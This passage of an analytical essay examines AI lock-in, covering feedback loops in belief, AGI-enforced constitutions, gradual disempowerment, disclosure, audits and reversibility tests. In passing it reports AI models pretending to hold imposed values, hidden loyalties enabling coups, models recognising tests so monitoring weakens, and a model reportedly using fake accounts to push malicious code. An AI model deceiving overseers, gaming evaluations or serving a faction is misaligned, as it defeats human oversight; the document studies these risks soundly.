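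Contracts can also outlast the chips. In October 2025 Meta arranged for funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl to own 80% of a $27 billion data-centre campus in Louisiana. Meta will rent the campus on an initial four-year lease, which it can extend. To get such a short lease, Meta guaranteed part of the campus's value for its first 16 years, so leaving early could require a large but capped payment. The contract sets out this cost, so it is much easier to estimate than the cost of leaving a protocol. But outsiders can seldom read such contracts in full, which may be the more serious part of the Bank's complaint.

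Debt adds to lock-in mainly because banks, bondholders and pension savers would lose money if society used less AI, which might make a government hesitate to restrict it. Debt therefore lowers *W*, the most that those able to leave would pay to do so, more than it raises *R*, the cost of leaving.

### Changing supplier and giving up AI

In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kim, Lee and colleagues argue that "AI Lock-In" is already in progress. They define it as excessive reliance on AI that erodes people's skills and ability to function independently, and leaves systems vulnerable when AI becomes unavailable or compromised. They see it emerging in individuals, societies and nations, and warn that service disruptions or geopolitical conflict could make it much worse. Their case draws on detailed scenarios.

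Scenarios can show how a failure might spread, but not that it has begun. The definition also combines conditions that can occur separately. The Pentagon relied on one supplier and was vulnerable to losing it, yet it could leave within months. The evidence that AI users lose skills is mixed. Kim and colleagues make a stronger case about vulnerability, which does not depend on lock-in. An organisation that can replace its AI in seven months may still be helpless in the first week after losing it. A second supplier doesn't help if both rent computers from the same data centre and that data centre fails.

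None of the exits described here was an attempt to give up AI. The Pentagon replaced one company's model with several others and kept encouraging staff to use them. One official told Vincent that subordinates could not submit work without running it through AI at least once. Italy went without ChatGPT for only four weeks, and people looked for ways around the block.

Sankar's own example suggests that giving up AI could be much more expensive than changing supplier. He said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Fifty people working 40 hours a week for two weeks is 4,000 hours, so keeping that pace without AI would take about a thousand times as much labour. He sells the software, and his figures leave out the people who check the result. But even if the saving were only a tenth as large, stopping would still be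 far more expensive than changing supplier. A military that stopped alone would also have to worry about rivals that still used AI.

Companies face a milder version of the same pressure, since one that gives up AI while its competitors keep it may lose customers. Companies could therefore find it fairly cheap to switch suppliers but too costly to stop using AI. A survey of how easily firms change models would not measure the cost of stopping.

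## Beliefs, values and power: the longest-lasting kinds of AI lock-in

A military that gave up AI would suffer serious consequences, but its leaders could still choose to do so. Some researchers worry about a longer-lasting kind of lock-in, in which nobody who wants a change has the power to make it. This could happen to people's beliefs, the values that govern them or their influence over their own institutions.

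### Two meanings of lock-in

Economic lock-in persists because leaving costs too much, while long-term lock-in means that some feature of the world stays fixed, or nearly so, for a very long time, whatever the reason. Most of the writing on long-term lock-in concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work at least as well as people can. In the 2022 essay *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman defined a feature as becoming locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was very uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards.

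In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows. Under this definition, lock-in doesn't require anything to stay constant. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might change a great deal over the centuries, but the long-run future could still depend on which country had dominated.

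The two meanings give the same result for Arthur's market, where either technology could win until one reaches its barrier, after which only that one can. They give different results for a dictator who could give up power at any time but never wants to. Such a ruler would not switch even if switching were free, so by the economic test nothing is locked in. MacAskill considers these cases central. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily not have happened, that last for much of civilisation's lifetime and that predictably change how good the future is. He sees no sharp line between lock-in and other path dependence.

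### When people and models teach each other

AI companies train models on what people write and which answers people prefer. People read the models' answers, and companies train new models on what those people then write and prefer. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) worked out when this loop would make a whole group settle on a false belief.

In their formal model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate a number, such as the safe dose of a drug. In every round, each of them makes a noisy measurement. The people report their estimates to the AI, but not to one another. The AI combines these estimates with its own and reports the result back. The listener weights each report by its confidence multiplied by a trust factor, which is λ₁ for the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ for each person's trust in the AI. A factor of 1 means that the listener trusts the report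 as much as their own evidence.

People go wrong because they treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier reports. They count the same evidence twice, become more confident than they should be and pass that confidence back to the AI. On each trip to the AI and back, the AI adds up *N* − 1 reports multiplied by λ₁, and each person multiplies the total by λ₂. Old confidence therefore changes on each round trip by a factor of

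(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this is below 1, old reports lose their influence and new measurements lead everybody to the truth. Above 1, confidence grows exponentially while evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so errors in the first few measurements outweigh everything learned later.

If four people use the AI and all the trust factors are 0.4, each round trip multiplies old confidence by 4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64, and after ten trips about 1% of it is left. If the factors are 0.6, the multiplier is 1.44, and after ten trips a single early report counts about 38 times as much as it did at first. The table shows how much trust is needed to cross the threshold when trust is the same in both directions.

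| People using the AI | Lock-in begins when trust exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each member of a large group less than they would each of a few friends. If the AI gave each user a weight of one divided by the number of users, the group would lock in only if people trusted the AI more than their own evidence. If that weight didn't shrink as the group grew, almost any trust would seem to be enough to lock in a group of millions.

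"False" can also mean only slightly wrong. When 100 people make independent errors, these largely cancel out, and the group would settle on a value off by about a tenth of a typical measurement error or less. Lock-in would do more damage if people started with a shared mistake, because averaging would not remove it and later evidence could no longer correct it.

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the equations with 100 simulated people, each played by a small language model, who repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" that could see all their opinions. On four political and social questions from Reddit, the group ended up near an extreme. The simulation probably exaggerates the effect, because copies of one model agree more easily than people do. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups of AIs lost variety as they revised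 stories, while mixed groups of people and AIs kept a better balance.

### The evidence from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public record of about 838,000 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT's models over a year. They extracted about 5.4 million ideas from it and grouped them into a tree, with specific ideas at the ends of the branches and broad subjects near the trunk. They measured how far apart two ideas picked at random from people's messages tended to be, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). In a tree of a million ideas, a group whose ideas all fell within one cluster of a thousand would score 0.5.

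They looked mainly at ideas about morality, politics and religion. Over the year, the variety of these ideas fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using the older GPT-3.5. They could study three dates when the site switched to a newer version of one of the models, and each time the trend in variety turned downwards. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and their main measure was not one of them.

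This is weak evidence for the feedback loop. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides learning from more recent users, so the loop may not have caused the change in trend. Four months of GPT-4 data are missing. The scores also depend more on which ideas people raise than on what they think of them, so two people on opposite sides of an argument about abortion could look similar. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why variety dropped. They recommend randomised trials, which chatbot companies could run most easily.

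A deeper problem with using loss of variety as an early sign is that, in the formal model, opinions also converge when the group is approaching the truth. Astronomers' views were becoming more alike in 1700, for example, because they were learning. A better test is whether people still change their minds when given new evidence, since in the model a group above the threshold responds less and less.

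*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) includes a test of this kind, though with simulated people. Models trained to discount reports that repeat earlier ones went through three rounds of recycled reports and then received one new piece of evidence. On average, the training reduced the drift in their beliefs and the errors in their updating by 65% to 77% in one family of models and 79% to 91% in another. Developers could therefore lower the multiplier, but only if they can tell which of their data came from people repeating an AI.

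Values could become fixed through the same loop, or because nobody updates the AI. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how a society's norms change when its members use AI often. In the model, the risk of lock-in is especially notable when developers align an AI with people's values once and do not adapt it as those values change.

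### A constitution that enforces itself

*AGI and Lock-in* is about deliberate lock-in. MacAskill retells its argument with the example of a government or alliance that dominates the world and wants to keep a constitution in force forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and pursue its enforcement, stores copies of that AGI in several places, and gives it control over the army and the police, which by then consist largely of AIs and robots. As the enforcing AIs learn and change, the government can reload the original and ask it whether they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

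The argument depends on AI being able to preserve goals exactly and enforce them, and on the arrangement being able to survive any disruption.

The most plausible part of the case for long-lasting AI lock-in is that a file can be preserved exactly. Suppose there are five copies, each of which independently has a 1% chance of being damaged each year, and every year the keepers compare them and repair any that differ from the majority. Most of the copies would be damaged in the same year only about once in 100,000 years. With nine copies, that would happen about once in 80 million years. Human institutions have no comparable way to preserve beliefs and values, because people die and their children often disagree with them.

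An exact copy preserves the goals that training produced, which may not be the ones the founders intended. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an AI capable of reasoning would treat values imposed under threat as outside constraints, and would pretend to hold them while looking for ways around them. If so, the constitution would fail, but the AI might then lock in its own aims. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that AI has only acquired preferences, which don't persist as human values do because they aren't rooted in a living body's need to survive. That may be true of a system whose behaviour changes with every user, but the objection is weaker for a stored copy, which can stay the same without a drive to survive.

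Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to enforce their orders, and those people might refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. But someone must first hand over that much power, and rivals must be unable to prevent it. MacAskill thinks a single dominant power is reasonably likely in the decades after AGI. He adds that two countries could instead bind themselves by treaty if each could confirm what the other's AIs would enforce, but nobody can yet inspect an AI thoroughly enough to do that.

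Contemporaries would have a good chance of noticing a government putting its army and police under AI control, since that would be hard to do without orders, contracts and equipment. They would be less likely to notice if somebody had secretly trained the AI to serve one person or faction. *Here Are The Pathways*, which lists ways an AI-assisted coup could lead to a lasting totalitarian regime, suggests auditing AI systems for such hidden loyalties. It also notes that little empirical work exists on the threat.

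The premise about surviving disruption is the hardest to meet. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting about 69 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its annual risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million, far lower than any government has achieved.

MacAskill replies that the things that bring regimes down could disappear. Rulers might live indefinitely or leave copies of themselves. Eventually there would be no major inventions left to make, so new technology would stop upsetting the balance of power. A world government would have no foreign rivals. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in one slot.

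History offers little support for a permanent advantage to defenders. MacAskill himself notes that castles and trenches each favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. His case relies partly on people settling other star systems, which would be very hard to conquer. Nobody can test that claim today, so the premise is possible but much less secure than the other two.

### Escape velocity

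MacAskill argues that lock-in might not need all of this technology first, so people might not be able to wait until it is close before deciding what to do. A government that has secured itself for ten years can use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could then come well before anyone has the means to lock in the future permanently, and he thinks it may already be possible to pass that point.

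Whether the process lasts depends on how the risk changes between stages. Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of falling in the first ten years, and each later stage is twice as long as the one before. If the risk stays at 10% per stage, the regime has a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or 10,230 years, but it will certainly fall eventually. If the risk halves at every stage, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling.

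Both regimes would look the same in their first decade. An observer would have to check whether the government was removing ways to lose power, for instance by making courts, elections or the consent of soldiers matter less. But rulers have often tried this and most of their regimes have ended, so treating each attempt as a point of no return would produce mostly false alarms.

### Losing influence a little at a time

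*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without a dictator, a coup or a rebellious AI. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. A state needs workers to tax and soldiers who will obey it, which has given it a reason to educate them and listen to them. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work, every state could become less responsive for the same reason.

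Each step in this process can look reasonable, since a firm or government that refuses to delegate to AI may fall behind its rivals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the result as a buildup of local and often rational decisions to delegate. Kulveit and colleagues add that fixing one problem can worsen another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income, which would protect living standards. But citizens would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes.

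People might not notice because the usual measures could look good. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century. If that share fell to 30% while the economy grew fourfold, workers' total income would still double. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for years as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do them all. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that in armed forces, too, people might detect small losses of control only after they had ceded authority.

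Kulveit and colleagues propose several things to measure instead:

- the share of national income that goes to AI, separately from labour and capital
- the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money it spends unsupervised
- how much of the most popular writing, music and film people still create
- how complicated laws have become, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them

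Statisticians could collect some of these figures now, and they would show influence declining, but not how much decline is too much. Kulveit and colleagues say researchers still need to identify the critical thresholds and work out how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, shows why that distinction is difficult. People can follow an AI's advice without being harmed, so counting how often they do it is weak evidence of harm. It matters more whether the AI has distorted their picture of reality or led them to value judgments that are not really their own.

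### Would people just let it happen?

The sociological objection to gradual scenarios comes from Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*. Kulveit and colleagues describe several mechanisms for these scenarios, but he objects that all the feedback in them makes the danger worse and none slows it down, as if society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly over AI. The European Union, China and the United States also regulate AI very differently, so he doubts that they would all lose control in the same way.

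Jedlička instead expects the future to branch. Fear of advanced AI might set off a political upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. A warning could then prevent what it predicts, as the 1990 forecast about internet addresses helped to do.

The objection makes a single smooth, worldwide decline less likely, but it does not rule out a decline. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out, and that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, and answer that a state with AI police might stop it before it began. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that opposition might also fail because, once AI systems allocate resources, institutions will see human deliberation as slow and expensive and cut it out,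 which removes the places where people could have objected.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing. Resistance works best while employers and governments still need the people who are resisting. A strike puts little pressure on a company that could replace the strikers the next day. If strikes over AI won less and less over the years, even in trades where unions stayed strong, that would be a sign that people were losing the kind of influence Kulveit and colleagues describe.

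*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes having little influence at one moment from losing every realistic means of getting it back, and counts only the second as permanent disempowerment. A country where AI makes most decisions may still be able to reverse them, while another that has delegated less may already have lost the officials who knew how to do so. In that case, the first country would have higher adoption figures but a better chance of recovering. To find out whether a country could still recover, somebody would have to take a decision back from AI and see whether people could carry it out.

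## Would AI lock-in be easier to detect?

In 1925 an outsider had very little evidence for judging whether leaded gasoline was becoming hard to abandon. Someone judging AI has far more evidence but much less time to use it. People could recognize lock-in in time only if there was a signal, outsiders could see it and tell it from a false alarm, and somebody could still act. AI does better than the older technologies on the first condition and worse on the last.

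### Many figures, but few about leaving

AI companies, investors and researchers regularly publish figures on how many people use AI, what it costs and what it can do. Writers such as MacAskill and Kulveit are also looking for lock-in before it happens, which hardly anyone did for gasoline cars.

Most of the figures measure use or capability, and neither shows how hard it would be to stop using AI. In Lambiotte's model, two populations with the same number of AI users and the same average skill ended up in opposite states. A hospital can come to depend on a mediocre system, and can easily drop an excellent one if its doctors have kept their skills.

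Even the best measurements of capability are hard to interpret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which records the company's pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A model that always gave the correct next piece a 25% chance would have a loss of 1.39, and one that gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

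Two days later METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls further in nine months than it did in five years at the old one.

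One explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but there are others. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of test text.

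According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, two broader indices of capability did not speed up at the same time. METR researchers hypothesize that the measures diverge because models differ in how well they use a longer answer to work through a problem, which loss does not capture.

Loss also misses gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The choice of capability test matters too. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. It did not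 speed up on the fourth, which gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code.

### What outsiders can see

Cotra and Denain estimate that the speed-up began in February, but the public learned of it only in late November. OpenAI had the figures all along. Pachocki wrote that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Anthropic released its own curve twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Both companies published voluntarily and could stop doing so.

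Using AI to do AI research is especially hard to see from outside, and may be the kind of delegation that matters most. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that society needs to slow down at this stage. Anthropic and others have used AI for years for tasks such as writing code that filters data. At the far extreme, an AI might one day build its successor without any human understanding the process. A company close to that extreme could find it very hard to return to research its own staff could follow.

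In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just under two, and that it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But the company also thought it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

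The public cannot check that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Even the full evidence might not have settled the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

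In October, METR had reviewed another part of the same risk report, on whether Anthropic's models might cause serious harm by pursuing aims that nobody intended. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. That reason will weaken as the models improve. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

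Anthropic could have vetoed that review, as Ethyl could veto the Bureau of Mines' study of leaded gasoline. But METR disclosed the veto at the top of the review and reported that Anthropic had removed nothing. Readers could therefore take the veto into account, which readers of the Bureau's results in 1924 could not do. The evaluators worked only from Anthropic's internal report, however, so they could find gaps in its argument more easily than facts it had left out.

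New state laws require AI developers to disclose some information. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours.

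These laws should reveal sudden failures much better than gradual dependence. A similar law in 1924 would have made Standard Oil report the deaths at its New Jersey plant, which became public anyway, but it would not have made carmakers report that their new engines needed lead. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that institutions devote their attention and best analysts to visible crises until nobody is left to study slow ones. Its model is speculative, but a reporting system that collects only incidents could encourage that habit.

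Auditors could look for slower changes if asked. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are set. The companies' commitments are voluntary, but Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

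All these measures apply to the companies that build AI, but much of the dependence forms among their customers. For example, an audit of Anthropic's safety controls would not necessarily have revealed how much the Pentagon relied on Claude.

### No earlier case to compare

The engineers who forecast a shortage of internet addresses could count the addresses already in use and extend the trend. Nobody has that kind of record for a society that let machines do much of its thinking. Researchers therefore do not know how often warnings of AI lock-in will be right, which matters a great deal when most technologies are harmless.

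They also disagree about causes even when they agree on the facts. METR estimated that AI itself accounted for 80% of the speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%, because Anthropic would also have given its faster researchers more computers for their experiments. He uses a model in which

research progress = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

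Suppose a company's research goes twice as fast. AI must have multiplied its researchers' output about 3.5 times if computing power stayed the same, but only twice if computing power also doubled. An outsider who knows only the speedup cannot tell which happened. In the first case, the company would have handed far more of its research to AI and would presumably find it harder to go back.

A newer problem is that AI models can recognise when someone is testing them. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that this is becoming more common, which makes models harder to monitor. The institute and Anthropic have disagreed over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists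 as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

This affects lock-in because good test results encourage people to hand over more work to AI. Results that are too favourable hold down *W*, the most that anyone would pay to leave, as Kehoe's threshold did for lead. Lead behaved the same way in Kehoe's laboratory as in the street, so an independent chemist with a cleaner room could correct him. With AI, an independent tester using the same methods might get the same misleading answer. Records of what models do in ordinary use are harder to distort in this way, but companies hold most of them.

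### Months instead of decades

The older cases left plenty of time for a slow response. The internet's engineers had seventeen years between their forecast and the time the last block of addresses was handed out. Eleven years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the discovery of the ozone hole, and it was still possible to replace CFCs after that. That pace fits AI badly. Illinois's governor signed the state's law in July 2026, and the first audits come in 2028, at least seventeen months later. By comparison, OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 in about a year.

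Companies can act faster than governments. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). No incident had prompted the delay. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him explaining that six weeks is a lot when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei put the American companies' lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months.

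The six-week delay will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers will keep working during the delay and can start the training run in January with better methods.

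Lifland's group expects more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei suggests a law requiring 60 to 90 days. The table gives the group's median estimates of the delay if companies applied the rule throughout the rapid improvement it expects.

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
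|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

These forecasts are very uncertain, and even the longest delay in the table is shorter than the nine months before the public saw OpenAI's speed-up. Lifland also thinks the 14-day rule is useful as practice, much like ARPA's 1982 rehearsal for cutting off the old protocol.

The power to act is concentrated in some respects. A handful of companies train the most capable models, much as a few chemical companies made most of the CFCs. But DuPont could sell a substitute refrigerant, whereas an AI company that slows down mostly loses ground to its rivals. Amodei thinks stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Lifland thinks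 making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. He thinks American companies should pause their research now to help bring about such an agreement.

Companies have promised before to stop selling a product if it proved harmful, as Standard Oil did with leaded gasoline and DuPont with CFCs. DuPont kept its promise, but only after outside scientists had proved the harm. Such a promise works only if someone independent is looking for the evidence and can find it before the company's rivals have made stopping pointless.

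Other kinds of AI lock-in may leave more time. A hospital has years in which to keep its doctors in practice, and the Pentagon changed suppliers within months. Time is shortest in AI research, where a company could delegate most of the work to AI between audits.

### Limits agreed in advance

People agree on a limit more easily before they know whom it will hurt. Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A similar limit would have helped with leaded gasoline. If a 1926 rule had capped its sales at 10% of the market until someone did the promised follow-up study, people would have had to address its safety while most cars still ran without lead.

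A limit on loss would catch a company that was improving its pretraining unusually fast. It would miss progress from reinforcement learning, and Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies would shift more effort there, even though reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. They may be unable to compare their loss figures, since loss depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into pieces. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase still prefers a limit on loss to one on computing power alone, because companies have been getting much more out of the same computers.

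Somebody also has to judge whether a company has crossed the limit. Anthropic reported in August that it had changed its threshold for automated AI research. It may have had good reason, but a company that sets, measures and revises its own limit can always interpret it so that the company hasn't crossed it. METR found that the models might already have crossed the threshold, which shows how much interpretations can vary. A limit would be more useful if it had a margin for error and an outside judge. Lifland thinks the government should be able to block a model, but he expects the judgments to be contested whoever makes them.

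None of these limits refers to dependence. A limit aimed at lock-in would restrict how far an organisation could extend its use of AI until it had shown that it could still manage without AI.

### Boundaries for a whole society

In March 2026 the University of Oxford and Theia Finance Labs, a research organisation, proposed looking for such limits across society. Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026) defines "Silicon Boundaries" as thresholds at which AI's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits. The idea comes from planetary boundaries, the environmental limits beyond which damage may become irreversible. The researchers identify nine areas of concern, including mental health, democratic stability and financial markets, and expect trouble in one to bring the limits in others closer.

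This could detect slow damage that no AI company measures, such as a loss of trust between people. But the researchers are still developing the indicators in a three-year programme, so nobody can yet say how near any boundary is. Jakob Thomä, who runs Theia Finance Labs, says the boundaries also move, with good regulation and alternatives to screens pushing them outwards and weak institutions bringing them closer. That is probably true of societies, but a forecaster could then explain a wrong warning by saying the boundary had moved, which would make false alarms hard to identify.

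The definition also combines harm and lock-in, which can happen decades apart. An indicator that compared harms with benefits would have missed the lock-in of the internet's addressing scheme, because the scheme was still doing far more good than harm at the time.

### Practice runs without AI

An organisation can learn about its dependence on AI by switching it off for a day and recording what stops. It would discover which tasks nobody can do by hand, which software contains a model nobody had listed, and whether a second supplier relies on the same data centre as the first. The Pentagon learned some of this only after ordering Claude's removal.

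A short practice run would miss a gradual loss of skill. Suppose doctors' detection rate had fallen from 28% to 23%, about the same loss as in the Polish study. To have an 80% chance of noticing, a hospital would need roughly 1,200 examinations before the change and 1,200 after it, all without AI. That is more than the four Polish centres together did in three months, so the run would have to last for months and cover several hospitals.

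People can also cope with a day's interruption by postponing work, which they could not do for a year. A successful trial run may depend on older staff who learned the job before AI, so an organisation should record who did the work, not just whether it got done. Even after ARPA's rehearsals, many sites were not ready when the real cutoff came.

### Taking a decision back

A stricter test is to return a task from AI to people and keep it there until they do it properly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists three conditions for delegation to remain reversible. People must still have effective rights to decide, something to replace the AI with, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. An auditor could check each of these. A benefits office, for example, might have the legal right to overrule its software but no staff who know how to assess a claim.

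This test measures *R*, the cost of leaving, more directly than any other available method. Forecasts of how long it would take to replace Claude at the Pentagon ranged from minutes to a year and a half, which suggests that asking experts is a poor substitute. Repeating the test would also show a trend. Suppose a ministry needs 4 weeks to take a task back in the first year, 6 in the second and 9 in the third, and could not tolerate more than 26. At the third test, while going back still takes only 9 weeks, the ministry could work out that if the time keeps growing by half each year, it will pass 26 weeks about two and a half years later.

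The tests cost money, and an organisation that chose its own tasks would be tempted to pick easy ones. The tests also don't measure *W*. The ministry may be able to take the work back in nine weeks and still refuse, because it has now budgeted for the savings. No one can run the test on model weights that are already public.

The largest omission from small tests is competition. One ministry can hire retired staff for its test and let its work slow down for a few weeks without much consequence. If every ministry and company had to take its work back from AI at once, they would all compete for the same few people, and a country that went first would bear the disruption while others kept the advantage of AI. Successful small tests could therefore make it look much easier to stop relying on AI than it would be for a whole economy.
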